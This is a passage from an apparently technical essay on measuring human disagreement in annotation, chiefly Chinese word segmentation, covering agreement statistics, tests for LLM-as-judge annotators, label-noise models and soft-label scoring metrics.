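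In the third study, *A corpus of Chinese word segmentation agreement* (Tsang, Yan and colleagues, 2024), 80 Hong Kong readers divided 500 sentences from newspapers, encyclopedias, a novel and other sources into words, with 20 readers for each sentence. The researchers recorded the share of readers who put a boundary after each character. On average, 92 per cent of readers agreed with the majority. But at 879 of the 9,813 positions, or 9 per cent, the share marking a boundary was between 30 and 70 per cent, and about 85 per cent of sentences contained at least one such position. Widening the range to 20 to 80 per cent raises the figures to 15 per cent of positions and 95 per cent of sentences. Most sentences of ordinary length therefore have no single division that readers agree on.

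Tsang and colleagues compared the disagreement with eye-tracking data from earlier experiments. Readers looked longer at words with disputed boundaries, even after the analysis accounted for word frequency, word length and number of strokes. The effect was small. Each standard deviation of disagreement lengthened a fixation of roughly a quarter of a second by 1 to 2 per cent. But some of the eye-tracking data came from students in Beijing reading simplified characters, whereas the people who marked the boundaries were in Hong Kong and used traditional characters. Disagreement in one group therefore predicted reading times in another, which would be hard to explain if the disagreement were just careless marking.

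### Why 0.76 and 92 per cent do not conflict

Sproat and colleagues measured agreement by counting words, while Tsang and colleagues counted positions between characters. Counting words exaggerates small differences, as the Li Le sentence showed. Tsang and colleagues explain their scoring with an example in which two imaginary readers each divide an 18-character sentence into nine words and differ at two positions. The readers' raw agreement is 89 per cent, but they share only six words, so precision and recall are both 0.67.

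The 92 per cent also can't be compared directly with agreement between pairs, because a majority of 75 per cent means that only 61 per cent of pairs agree. The mean and standard deviation that Tsang and colleagues report (0.92 and 0.13) imply that two of their readers would agree at about 88 per cent of positions, slightly below the session means of 89 to 92 per cent in Wang and colleagues' data. Tsang and colleagues tested their 0.92 against a baseline of 0.5, which they describe as complete disagreement. A fairer baseline would be 0.59, the average majority if 20 people marked boundaries by coin toss, which is above 0.5 because exact ties are rare. Their conclusion would still clearly hold.

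The instructions differed too. People often read several words without a pause, so asking for pauses probably encouraged some speakers to make longer units. Sproat and colleagues' results hint at this. A crude program they tested, which always took the shortest match in a dictionary, had a similarity of around 0.60 to four of the speakers but only 0.42 and 0.43 to the other two, as one would expect if those two had marked fewer places.

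Wang and colleagues' participants also had to put a slash after every punctuation mark and at the end of every sentence, which guarantees some agreement. Under the paper's definitions these intervals count, but Wang and colleagues don't say whether they removed them before computing agreement. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2015), in *Create a Manual Chinese Word Segmentation Dataset Using Crowdsourcing Method*, give the sentence lengths for the same data without punctuation, but that doesn't settle the question. Even if one interval in ten were compulsory, removing those intervals would lower raw agreement only from 0.92 to 0.91. Tsai, McConkie and Zheng (1998), in *Lexical Parsing by Chinese Readers*, avoided the problem by excluding the 31 boundaries at punctuation in a 300-character story.

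### The readout as one more judge

Once several people have divided the same text, a researcher can compare the readout with each person's division, just as the people's divisions are compared with each other. Sproat and colleagues did this with their segmenter. Its average similarity to the six speakers was 0.75, which they describe as about 99 per cent of the agreement between humans.

That comparison is too generous. Two of the mainland speakers, M1 and M2, divided the text differently from everyone else, while the third, M3, resembled the speakers from Taiwan. More than half of the 15 human pairs match one of these two with one of the other four, and those pairs lower the human average. Only a third of the system's comparisons involve M1 or M2. It is fairer to leave out each speaker in turn and compare that speaker and the system with the same five people. The published figures give these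 averages:

| Speaker left out | Speaker against the other five | System against the same five |
|---|---|---|
| M1 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| M2 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| M3 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| T1 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| T2 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| T3 | 0.76 | 0.75 |

The system does better than M1 and M2 and worse than the rest, though only slightly worse than T3. A simple program that always took the longest match in the dictionary gives a lower bound of 0.73 against the six speakers, so the system's 0.75 is less impressive than its closeness to 0.76 suggests.

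Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned the leave-one-out comparison into a statistical test. They designed it to decide whether a language model can replace human annotators, but it needs only a label for each item, so it can also be applied to a readout. The test leaves out each annotator in turn and counts, for each item, how many of the remaining annotators agree with the readout and how many agree with the person left out. Let ρᶠ be the share of items on which the readout does at least as well as the person, and ρʰ the share on which the person does at least as well as the readout. Items where the two give the same label count towards both shares, so the result depends on the items where they differ. The readout beats that person if ρᶠ is significantly greater than ρʰ − ε, where ε is a margin, and it passes if it beats at least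 half of the annotators after a correction for running several tests. Calderon and colleagues recommend at least three annotators and 50 to 100 items.

The allowance ε represents the money and effort saved by not hiring people. A researcher validating a readout has no such savings to weigh, so it makes more sense to set ε, before seeing the results, to the largest shortfall that would still count as human-like. Setting it to zero would be too strict, because a readout exactly as good as a person would then usually fail. Neighbouring intervals aren't independent, so the test should treat whole sentences as its items to avoid overstating the evidence.

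Calderon and colleagues' test requires the same annotators to label every item. Omar and colleagues removed that requirement. Their procedure repeatedly draws a random sample of items, picks a few human labels for each, and replaces one of them with the model's. It then compares Krippendorff's alpha for the mixed panel with alpha for the all-human panel. By default, the model passes if disagreement, defined as 1 − α, rises by no more than a tenth, with 95 per cent confidence. If the humans have an alpha of 0.78, the mixed panel's alpha can be at most 0.022 lower. About 100 items are often enough for the test. The models passed in 71 of 201 pairings of a language model with a dataset. Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when human alpha is below 0.2, because there is then too little agreement to preserve.

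The researcher can also pool people's decisions, taking the majority decision at each interval and scoring the readout against it. The researcher must score each person the same way, but with that person's own vote removed from the majority, since including it would inflate their agreement. Because each interval gets a separate vote, the majority division can be one that nobody produced.

Wu and Fung, in *Improving Chinese Tokenization with Linguistic Filters on Statistical Lexical Acquisition* (1994), scored whole words. In their method, n judges divide the text into words without seeing the program's output, and a word in the output counts as correct if at least k judges produced it. A low k accepts several divisions of the same string, and setting k equal to n requires unanimity. With eight judges, their program's precision ranged from about 90 per cent at the most lenient setting to 30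 per cent at the strictest.

The rule can separate two divisions of 李乐到达奔驰公司 "Li Le arrives at the Benz company" that had the same F1 of 0.25 against Microsoft's standard. Let the four corpora that divide this sentence serve as judges:

| Division | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 李 / 乐 / 到达 / 奔驰 / 公司 | 5/5 | 3/5 | 3/5 | 1/5 |
| 李乐 / 到 / 达奔 / 驰 / 公司 | 2/5 | 2/5 | 2/5 | 0/5 |

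The first division is Peking University's own, so it necessarily scores 5/5 when one judge is enough. But it stays ahead at every setting, because its other differences from Microsoft's division are in granularity, and at least some of the corpora share them. No corpus contains 到, 达奔 or 驰 as a word in this sentence, so the second division gets no credit for them, however low k is.

Wu and Fung report only precision. Recall is straightforward to calculate when k is more than half of n, because two overlapping words can't then both qualify. When k is half of n or less, 奔驰 and 奔驰公司 might both count as correct, though no single division of the text could include both. The rule also needs a human comparison. A precision of 30 per cent under unanimity is low, but a ninth person's words might not have scored much higher, and Wu and Fung don't report that comparison.

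All these methods work best with a readout that does not depend on a segmentation standard, such as an attention head or a learned feature. A probe trained on Peking University's labels learns that standard's conventions, so comparing the probe with ordinary readers partly compares the standard with those readers. Researchers can avoid this by training the probe on some readers' labels and testing it on new sentences labeled by other readers.

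### Human agreement as a ceiling

The ceiling on a model's score is higher than the level of agreement between humans, which people often treat as the limit. In the standard theory of measurement, each annotator's labels combine an underlying signal with independent noise, and reliability is the correlation between two annotators' labels. A readout that captured the signal perfectly would differ from an annotator's labels only because of that annotator's noise, and its correlation with those labels would be the square root of their reliability. For yes-or-no labels with similar frequencies, kappa is about the same as the correlation between annotators, so Wang and colleagues' Fleiss' kappa of 0.78 can serve as the reliability of a single annotator. The ceiling is then √0.78, or about 0.88.

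The ceiling exceeds 0.78 because a perfect readout adds no mistakes to those of the reader it is compared with. If half of all intervals are really boundaries and each reader gets a random 6 per cent wrong, two readers will agree on about 89 per cent of intervals, while a perfect readout will agree with each of them on 94 per cent. A readout that agrees with people more than they agree with each other is therefore not suspicious in itself.

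Wang and colleagues suggest that segmenters with F-scores above 0.97 may be overfitted, given that speakers agree at only about 0.9. They acknowledge that kappa and F-scores aren't directly comparable. But those segmenters also learn a written standard, and trained annotators following one can agree much more closely. Shen and colleagues report 99.10 per cent agreement. The highest score we should expect from a segmenter therefore depends on who labelled the data and what instructions they had.

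Pooling raises it because independent errors tend to cancel. If one annotator has reliability r, the average of n annotators has reliability nr / (1 + (n − 1)r), a result known as the Spearman–Brown formula. Starting from 0.78, it gives:

| Readers pooled | Reliability of the average | Highest correlation to expect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| 20 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

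The calculation implies that, with 20 readers per sentence, noise in the labels would explain little of a low score, but only if readers depart from a common answer independently and at random. Tsang and colleagues' data contradict that assumption. If each reader made random errors at the rate needed for 88 per cent pairwise agreement, the readers would split 70–30 or more evenly at only about a dozen of the 9,813 positions. They did so at 879. Disagreement is concentrated at particular positions, and adding readers there would only give a more precise measure of the split.

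Pooling judgments can hide a minority who agree with each other. In Sproat and colleagues' study, speakers M1 and M2 look like the two worst judges in the leave-one-out comparison, yet each was more similar to the other (0.77) than to any of the remaining four. A readout that divided text as they did would score poorly against the majority, and the pooled label's high reliability would make the model seem at fault. Omar and colleagues warn that a model can also pass their test while failing to match a smaller group of annotators. They suggest running the test within each group, which requires knowing what the groups are. A table of agreement between every pair of annotators is a sensible first check.

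Sometimes groups differ only in how readily they mark a boundary. Tsai and colleagues gave their 300-character story to 69 students in Beijing and 69 in Kaohsiung, Taiwan. The Beijing students marked 122 of the 269 eligible intervals on average, compared with 98 for the Taiwanese students. But the two groups' results correlated at 0.96 across the intervals, so they largely agreed about which places were more like word boundaries. Even if a typical Beijing student marked every boundary that a typical Taiwanese student did, the difference in number would limit their raw agreement to 91 per cent and their kappa to 0.82. Before choosing a threshold for a graded readout, such as how strongly a learned feature fires, it is therefore worth measuring the readout's correlation with the share of readers who mark each boundary. Researchers can then set a separate threshold for each group.

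Readers can also agree with each other but disagree with the reference scheme. Liu, Li and colleagues (2013), in *Do Chinese Readers Follow the National Standard Rules for Word Segmentation*, asked 142 students in Beijing to divide 200 sentences into words and compared the results with the mainland national standard. The standard treats auxiliary words, most often the particle 的, as separate units. On average, only 31 per cent of readers put a boundary before them, while 88 per cent put one after. Only 8 per cent put a boundary before a measure word, which Chinese places between a number and a noun. A readout that attached 的 to the word before it would match most of these readers but would nearly always be wrong under the national standard.

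## Separating labelling mistakes from lasting disagreement

The Beijing students who attached 的 to the word before it broke the national standard's rule, but they did so too regularly for carelessness to explain it. An agreement score can't show this. It is just as low when two annotators are careless as when they have learned different rules. To find out which, a researcher needs to distinguish at least five causes:

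| Cause | Example | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | An annotator splits 到达 "arrive" by accident | The same person corrects the label on a second look |
| Vague rule | A standard joins bound morphemes but doesn't cover 鸭 "duck", which is only partly free | Votes are often nearly tied where the rule applies, and individuals waver too |
| Overlapping categories | A sentence praises a product's speed and comfort, but only one label is allowed | Annotators agree about each quality but choose different labels |
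| Different conventions | One annotator separates surnames from given names and another joins them | Both repeat their own labels, and a simple rule predicts where they differ |
| Different values | Two annotators disagree about whether a chatbot may ask a follow-up question on a harmful topic | They still differ after agreeing on what the text contains and what the instructions mean |

These signs depend heavily on whether each person's labels are stable. Gruber, Alber and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation*, point out that subjective labels can differ between annotators yet be entirely predictable for each one, whereas ambiguity makes each individual's labels less predictable too. They also warn against circular reasoning, where researchers call a task subjective because people disagree, then explain the disagreement by the task's subjectivity.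 Researchers need more evidence than one round of labels to avoid this.

Plank, Hovy and Søgaard (2014), in *Linguistically debatable or just plain wrong?*, questioned whether annotation projects should try to minimise disagreement even about parts of speech, which seem less open to dispute than safety. The disagreements they studied were systematic across kinds of text and, to some extent, across languages, which random errors would be unlikely to produce. They also examined which tags annotators confused, and found that most disagreements concerned linguistically debatable cases rather than errors. The second finding is the stronger evidence of lasting disagreement, because annotators who share a misunderstanding also make systematic mistakes. For example, there are grammatical arguments for tagging "rental" in "rental equipment", a phrase from Hewitt and Liang's probing study, as a noun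 or as an adjective, but none for tagging it as a verb, which would be an error.

### Asking the same person again

The simplest test is to have annotators label some items twice. If they all had the same answer in mind and departed from it only at random, two annotators would agree with each other about as often as one agreed with themselves. For example, if annotators repeat 96 per cent of their own segmentation decisions but agree with each other on only 90 per cent, random slips can explain about four points of the ten-point disagreement, and the rest comes from more lasting differences between annotators.

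Rair, Goupil and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black-Box Labels*, ran such a test with five procurement experts, who sorted sentences from business documents by the reason each sentence gave for buying something. The categories were performance and efficiency, user experience and brand value, obligation and safety, and no persuasive value. Experts repeated their own labels 71 to 90 per cent of the time, depending on the person, while Fleiss' kappa between experts was about 0.28. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, so it can't be compared directly with those percentages, but a kappa of 0.28 means raw agreement was below 71 per cent unless more than 70 per cent of the labels fell into one category. Such a concentration is unlikely in a sample chosen for its variety, so the experts probably disagreed with each other more than with their own earlier labels.

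People who remember their first answer will look more consistent than they are. A changed label also isn't necessarily a mistake. In this study, the changes were concentrated in complex sentences, such as those that fitted several categories, where an expert may have chosen one defensible label the first time and another the second.

### Asking people to check their own reasons

In *VARIERR NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), four annotators labelled 500 items for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a statement follows from a text (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). They could give an item more than one label, and they wrote a sentence explaining each label. At least a month later, they saw everyone's labels and explanations, without names, and judged whether each explanation made sense for its label. A label counts as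 an error if none of the people who gave it still approved their own explanation.

One text puts the price of a newspaper insert as low as 5 or 6 cents, and the statement paired with it is that inserts can cost as much as $5. An annotator who chose entailment had apparently misread cents as dollars, and all four annotators later rejected that label. Another annotator chose contradiction because the text mentions cents, not dollars. That annotator also withdrew the label later, so it counts as an error, but two of the other three annotators accepted it. The annotator may have changed their mind after reading the argument for neutral, which was that the text gives only the lowest price. The procedure doesn't distinguish such a change of mind from a misreading.

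In a study by Weber-Genzel and colleagues, annotators approved 88.6 per cent of the 1,933 explanations they had given for their own labels. Dropping the rest raised Krippendorff's alpha from 0.35 to 0.50, so disagreement relative to chance (1 − α) fell by about a quarter. Most of the disagreement therefore remained after annotators reviewed their own labels. The remaining share could well be lower in ordinary data, because the researchers drew their items from a collection of texts that earlier annotators had disagreed about. Alpha rose to 0.69 when the researchers kept only labels whose explanations at least two of the other three annotators approved, but some of that rise is automatic, since the filter favours popular readings.

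The procedure would suit segmentation. Wang and colleagues check for segments that make no sense and for indivisible segments that have been split, but this catches only mistakes that produce an impossible division. Asking readers to explain their boundaries later would also catch plausible boundaries they never intended.

### Unstable criteria and overlapping categories

Rair and colleagues also developed a diagnostic that distinguishes vague rules from overlapping categories before anyone settles on gold labels. Their experts broke each of the three persuasive categories into three yes-or-no questions, such as whether a sentence mentions a financial gain. Five language models then answered all nine questions for 4,699 sentences.

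A criterion is unstable if the votes on it are often nearly tied, at 3–2 or 2–3. The calculation leaves out sentences where all five models answered no, since they would make a rarely relevant criterion look reliable. The least stable criterion asked whether a sentence presents an action as necessary to avoid danger or a sanction, or to guarantee minimum protection. Votes were nearly tied on 38.2 per cent of the remaining sentences and unanimously yes on 20.1 per cent. For the criterion on perceived quality, the figures were 23.3 and 44.9 per cent. Rair and colleagues blame the wording of the least stable criterion, which leaves annotators to decide whether "mandatory" means legally, contractually or operationally required. Its share of near-ties ranged from 29.5 to 46.2 per cent in their robustness checks, so the exact figure is uncertain. But it was always among the three least stable criteria,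 both when all five models came from the original panel and in every variation of that panel.

Categories overlap when one sentence triggers criteria from two or more of them. This happened in 870 of the 1,951 sentences that triggered any category, or 44.6 per cent. A single yes vote triggered a criterion, but requiring three lowered the figure only to 36.4 per cent. For example, "This runs 10× faster and feels intuitive" fits both performance and user experience. Annotators can agree completely about what such a sentence means and still choose different labels. They need a rule for choosing between the categories, or permission to use both, because sharper definitions won't help them.

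The experts' labels give this some support. The experts split most often between performance and user experience, on 37.5 per cent of the sentences that triggered any category, and the models also triggered this pair together most often. The other two pairs ranked in opposite orders for the experts and the models, though the experts' split rates for them were close (16.5 and 14.9 per cent). The experts assigned categories without answering the nine questions, so their labels aren't a direct test of which criteria are unstable.

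For segmentation, the criteria could be the tests for what counts as a word, which conflict on strings such as 江水 "river water". Annotators might agree on every test result and still choose different labels, unless the standard specifies which test takes priority.

Rair and colleagues acknowledge that near-ties can also arise when two groups of annotators each apply their own reading consistently. Counting votes can't reveal this, because a 3–2 split looks the same whichever three annotators agree.

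### How Dawid and Skene's model treats a consistent minority

Some statistical models do keep track of who gave which label. The classic example, which Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published in 1979, estimates the true labels and each annotator's reliability together, as Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) recount in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*. It assumes that every item has one true label. Each annotator i has a set of error rates, πᵢ(l | k), the probability of giving label l when the true label is k. Given the true label, annotators make their choices independently. If a share pₖ of all items have true label k, then for an item that annotators 1 to n labelled l₁ to lₙ:

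P(true label is k) ∝ pₖ × π₁(l₁ | k) × … × πₙ(lₙ | k)

The usual algorithm first treats the majority label as true and calculates each annotator's error rates from it. It then uses those rates to recalculate the probability of each label, and repeats the two steps until the results barely change. This works well when some annotators are careless, because it gives their labels less weight.

Now suppose three annotators follow a coarse segmentation standard and two a fine one, and nobody makes a mistake. Of 100 intervals, 50 are boundaries under both standards, 20 are boundaries only under the fine one, such as the interval between 李 and 乐 in Li Le's name, and 30 are boundaries under neither. The majority follows the coarse standard, so the model estimates:

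| Annotators | True boundaries marked | False boundaries marked | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three following the coarse standard | 50 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 100% |
| Two following the fine standard | 50 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 80% |

The two fine annotators followed their standard perfectly, but the model estimates that they mark a boundary at 40 per cent of the intervals that shouldn't have one. Further rounds of calculation don't correct this. Even if every annotator also slips at 2 per cent of intervals, the formula gives odds of about 20,000 to 1 against a boundary at a disputed interval, although two of the five annotators marked one. These errors arise because the model assumes independence, and so counts the three coarse answers as three separate pieces of evidence when they are one rule applied three times.

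If three annotators followed the fine standard and two the coarse one, the coarse annotators would appear to miss 20 of 70 true boundaries. The estimated accuracy therefore depends on which standard has more followers, not on which is better. If the coarse standard had the majority, a researcher who scored a readout against the estimated labels would count every extra boundary from the fine standard as an error, with apparently overwhelming confidence.

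Researchers can detect this problem by checking whether annotators' supposed errors coincide more often than the model predicts, and they should do so before trusting the estimated accuracies. If the two fine annotators in the example inserted false boundaries independently at a rate of 40 per cent, both would do so at about 8 of the 50 places, and only one would at about 24. Instead, both insert a boundary at 20 of the places, and neither ever does so alone.

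### Testing for one shared truth

Chew and colleagues proposed a test of whether a task behaves as if it had one shared truth, and applied it to the second round of VariErr. They modelled the chance that a judge approves another annotator's label and explanation, or their own:

log-odds of approval = average + labeller + judge + item + labeller–judge pair

The variance of each term shows how much that source matters. If there is one shared truth, item variance should dominate, because some items are hard for everybody. If people have their own stable truths, the labeller and pair variances should be much larger than the item variance. The last column below converts the published estimates into approval rates one standard deviation below and above the average:

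| Source of variation | Variance | Range of approval rates |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | 1.16 | 76–97% |
| Item | 0.94 | 78–96% |
| Labeller–judge pair | 0.23 | 86–94% |
| Labeller | 0.02 | 89–92% |

Chew and colleagues conclude that individual truths describe VariErr better than a shared one, but this doesn't match their own variance estimates. The labeller and pair variances were both much smaller than the item variance. They also count the variance between judges as evidence of individual truths, and only that variance exceeded the item variance. But a strict judge may agree with everybody else on the answer and demand a better explanation for it. The judge variance was also estimated from just four judges.

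The pair term is the most direct sign that annotators form camps. But in 4 of the 16 pairs the labeller and the judge are the same person, so some of this variance may come from people favouring their own explanations. Chew and colleagues add that two annotators may agree because they use the same shortcut or had the same training. The results of their test on VariErr are therefore mixed. With more annotators, the test could be useful for segmentation, where annotators who follow a coarse standard should approve each other's boundaries more often than those of annotators who follow a fine one.

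### A classifier that agreed with people more than they agreed with each other

Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, studied a language model that reasons in writing about whether to join a conversation. To compare the model's stated reasons with what probes found in its activations, they had GPT-5 sort the reasons into five types, such as correcting a fact or providing data. Two people then labelled 120 of the texts independently, without seeing GPT-5's answers:

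| Pair | Same label | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 and GPT-5 | 66 of 120 | 0.42 |
| Annotator 2 and GPT-5 | 79 of 120 | 0.53 |
| Annotator 1 and annotator 2 | 46 of 120 | 0.21 |

Mendi and Bent concluded that people can't apply the five types reliably, and that the remaining disagreement with GPT-5 comes more from unclear boundaries between the types than from errors by GPT-5. The counts support the second conclusion, since GPT-5 chose the same type in 41 of the 46 cases where the two people agreed.

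The case against the taxonomy is weaker. Suppose GPT-5 was always right, and each annotator either gave the right type or picked one at random in proportion to how common it was. The kappa between the two annotators would then be about 0.42 × 0.53 = 0.22, almost exactly the observed value. Careless labelling could therefore produce the same scores as a bad taxonomy. The most frequent confusions all involved data provision, but carelessness would often produce those too, because data provision was the most common type. Annotator 1 used the type "synthesis or reframing" 16 times, compared with 36 for annotator 2 and 34 for GPT-5, which is a clearer sign of different conventions. Mendi and Bent don't report asking either annotator to label the texts again. If both had repeated their own labels, that would have suggested two stable readings of the types and made carelessness unlikely.

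### Inferring annotators' rules about safety

In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) tried to find out why people disagree about which chatbot responses are unsafe. They inferred each annotator's rules from the labels alone, because collecting explanations is expensive and people often misreport how they reached a decision.

The method uses language models to compile a list of concepts relevant to safety, such as ammunition. Software marks which concepts are present in each text, without judging whether they are harmful. The researchers then fit a small, readable model to each annotator's labels. One version adds up non-negative weights for the concepts present and predicts "unsafe" if the total is high enough. The other learns rules of the form "unsafe if A and B are both present, or if C is". Because every model uses the same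 list of concepts, researchers can compare two annotators by looking for rules that appear in only one of their models.

Oesterling and colleagues tested this on two artificial annotators, both versions of GPT-4o. They told "Alice" to treat weapons as safe and "Bob" to treat drugs as safe. As expected, the features found only in Alice's model all concerned drugs, and those found only in Bob's all concerned weapons. For five ordinary language-model annotators, the small models predicted 71 to 83 per cent of labels correctly on one dataset, so they did not capture a fair amount of what determined the labels.

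The researchers then turned to human ratings of 350 conversations, each rated by 123 people. The raters were supposed to judge only the chatbot's response. Comparing each rater's rules with those fitted to safety experts' labels revealed three patterns:

- Some raters marked a conversation unsafe because the user had said something harmful, even when the chatbot responded safely. The researchers interpret this as a misunderstanding of the task.
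- Some considered it unsafe for the chatbot to change the subject without refusing or correcting the user. The instructions didn't clearly cover this.
- Some objected to follow-up questions about harmful topics, which the instructions didn't clearly cover either.

Oesterling and colleagues also fitted models to the majority labels within demographic groups. In one conversation, a user claimed that the Earth is flat and the chatbot responded warmly before changing the subject. Millennials tended to rate this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. Most groups had rules that picked out conversations they considered unsafe but the overall majority considered safe, so a majority vote would erase those judgements. But different rules don't always reflect different judgements, because some of the rules unique to one group just redescribed conversations that both groups had labelled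 alike.

The method shows what annotators disagree about, but Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show why. They add that disagreement caused by vague instructions is hard to separate from disagreement caused by different values, since clarifying an instruction often means choosing whose values it should follow. A rater who marks a conversation unsafe because the user was abusive may have misread the instructions, or may believe that a chatbot shouldn't respond politely to abuse. Researchers could explain the task again and ask the same raters to relabel those conversations, giving a reason each time. Raters who had misread the instructions should change their labels, while those who object to the polite response should keep theirs and give that objection as the reason.

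## Scoring against the spread of human judgments

If raters who disagree keep their answers after hearing the task explained again, choosing one label as gold discards information. A soft label preserves it as the share of annotators who chose each label. If 11 of 20 readers put a word boundary at an interval, its soft label is 0.55 for "boundary" and 0.45 for "no boundary". Tsang and colleagues' corpus and Wang and colleagues' data supply such shares for Chinese. Barbara Plank argued in *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) that accuracy against a single gold label is misleading on many tasks, and that evaluation should also compare models' output with the full spread of human labels.

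Scoring against the spread of human judgments requires a graded readout. A probe already outputs a probability for each label, but a researcher using a learned feature first has to convert the feature's activation strength into a probability.

### Two readouts on five intervals

Suppose we have two readouts, A and B, for five intervals:

| Interval | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of readers marking a boundary | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
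| Readout A | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.35 |
| Readout B | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

If we score A and B against the majority decision and count anything above 0.5 as a boundary, B gets all five intervals right and A gets four. A's one mistake is at interval 3, where its score is only 0.10 below the share of readers who saw a boundary. B gives 0.95 there, although nearly half the readers saw no boundary.

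Squared distance reverses the ranking. With p for the human share, q for the readout and N for the number of intervals, it is

(1/N) Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ)²

which comes to 0.004 for A and 0.049 for B. The soft Brier score, as *Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision* (2026) defines it, adds up the squared distances for all labels. With two labels that doubles both figures, so it's worth checking which version a paper uses.

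### What each score rewards

Cross-entropy is the most common alternative. For one item it is

H(p, q) = −Σ pₖ log qₖ

where k runs over the labels. It measures how surprising people's labels would be to someone who expected them in the proportions q. Even a perfect readout doesn't score zero, because people's labels remain unpredictable when people disagree. The lowest possible value is the entropy of the human labels, H(p) = −Σ pₖ log pₖ, which with base-2 logarithms is 0 bits for a unanimous interval and 1 bit for an even split. For our five intervals this floor averages 0.469 bits. A's cross-entropy of 0.509 is therefore nearly as low as it could be, while B's is 0.864. A dataset with more disagreement has a higher floor, so raw cross-entropies from different datasets aren't comparable.

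Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence subtracts the floor, H(p), from the cross-entropy: D(p‖q) = H(p, q) − H(p). Its penalty for misplaced certainty has no upper limit. If B had given 0.0001 instead of 0.02 at interval 5, its divergence there would have risen from 0.83 to 3.1 bits, but its squared distance only from 0.078 to 0.090. KL divergence also heavily penalizes slight hedging where everyone agrees. Intervals 1 and 2 account for about three-quarters of A's total divergence but a quarter of its total squared distance.

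The order of p and q matters. In *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) reject the reverse divergence, D(q‖p), because they mistakenly think it is smallest when a model puts all its probability on the most popular label. For shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the reverse divergence is zero if the model matches them and 0.74 bits if it gives the top label a probability of 1. It can favour a single label only if something prevents the model from reproducing the shares. A better reason to avoid it is that it becomes infinite when a readout gives any probability to a label nobody chose, as A and B both do at intervals 1 and 2.

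Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids infinities by averaging D(p‖m) and D(q‖m), where m is the midpoint of p and q. It is symmetric in p and q and ranges from 0 to 1 bit.

Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues (2025), in *Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation*, proposed scores that are easier to interpret. They borrowed the idea from remote sensing, where one patch of a satellite image can be part land and part water. Harju and Mesaros had already adapted it to audio in *Evaluating Classification Systems Against Soft Labels with Fuzzy Precision and Recall* (2023). Soft accuracy takes the smaller of p and q for each label, adds these up, and averages over items:

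soft accuracy = (1/N) Σ min(pᵢₖ, qᵢₖ)

B's score of 0.84 means that its probabilities and the human shares overlap by 84 per cent. Soft F1 is 2 Σ min(p, q) / Σ (p + q), and a researcher can calculate it for a rare label alone. If nobody disagrees and the readout gives only 0s and 1s, the two measures become ordinary accuracy and F1.

Kurniawan and colleagues also proved that soft accuracy never exceeds 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, so the second measure can make a poor prediction look good. For B at interval 3, soft accuracy is 0.60, while 1 minus the divergence is 0.83.

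Entropy correlation measures only whether the readout is less certain where people are more divided. It ignores which label is which, so a readout that swapped "boundary" and "no boundary" throughout could still score a perfect 1. In Kurniawan and colleagues' simulations, it was only weakly related to the other scores, while soft accuracy and the Jensen–Shannon score correlated with each other above 0.9.

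| Score | A | B | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the majority | 4/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 |
| Mean squared distance | 0.004 | 0.049 | 0 |
| Cross-entropy (bits) | 0.509 | 0.864 | 0.469 |
| KL divergence (bits) | 0.040 | 0.395 | 0 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence (bits) | 0.013 | 0.065 | 0 |
| Soft accuracy | 0.94 | 0.84 | 1 |
| Soft F1 for "boundary" | 0.94 | 0.86 | 1 |
| Entropy correlation | 1.00 | 0.84 | 1 |

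Practice is moving away from cross-entropy. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition for systems that learn from disagreement. The organisers replaced cross-entropy with Manhattan distance, the sum of the absolute differences between p and q, after earlier work found that cross-entropy behaves counterintuitively. Soft accuracy is 1 minus half the Manhattan distance, so ranking readouts by either measure gives the same order. For ratings on a scale, such as sarcasm from 1 to 6, the organisers used Wasserstein distance, which also accounts for how far along the scale the probability would have to move. Predicting 2 when people chose 1 therefore gives a smaller error than predicting 6.

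### How many annotators a share needs

The share of a few annotators who make a given judgment is a rough estimate of the share in a larger group. Its standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share and n is the number of annotators. For a share of 0.5, the standard error is 0.22 with five annotators, 0.11 with the 20 readers per sentence in Tsang and colleagues' corpus, and 0.04 with the roughly 130 annotators in Wang and colleagues' data.

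Sampling error also affects the score. Suppose the five shares in the example matched the whole population of readers exactly. A readout that reproduced those shares perfectly would still have an expected squared distance of 0.022 when scored against a fresh sample of five readers, more than five times A's figure. With 130 readers, the expected squared distance would be less than 0.001. Sampling error adds the same amount on average to every readout's squared distance, so it doesn't systematically favour A or B, but it makes the score itself hard to interpret without knowing how many readers were sampled.

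Soft accuracy has a worse problem with small samples: it can score an exaggerated readout above a correct one. If 90 per cent of all readers would mark a boundary, a sample of five is unanimous 59 per cent of the time. Across samples of that size, a readout of 1.0 has an expected soft accuracy of 0.90, while the correct readout of 0.9 has 0.88. Squared distance and cross-entropy are safer with few annotators, because the true share gets the best expected score whatever the sample size.

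### Whose uncertainty a share describes

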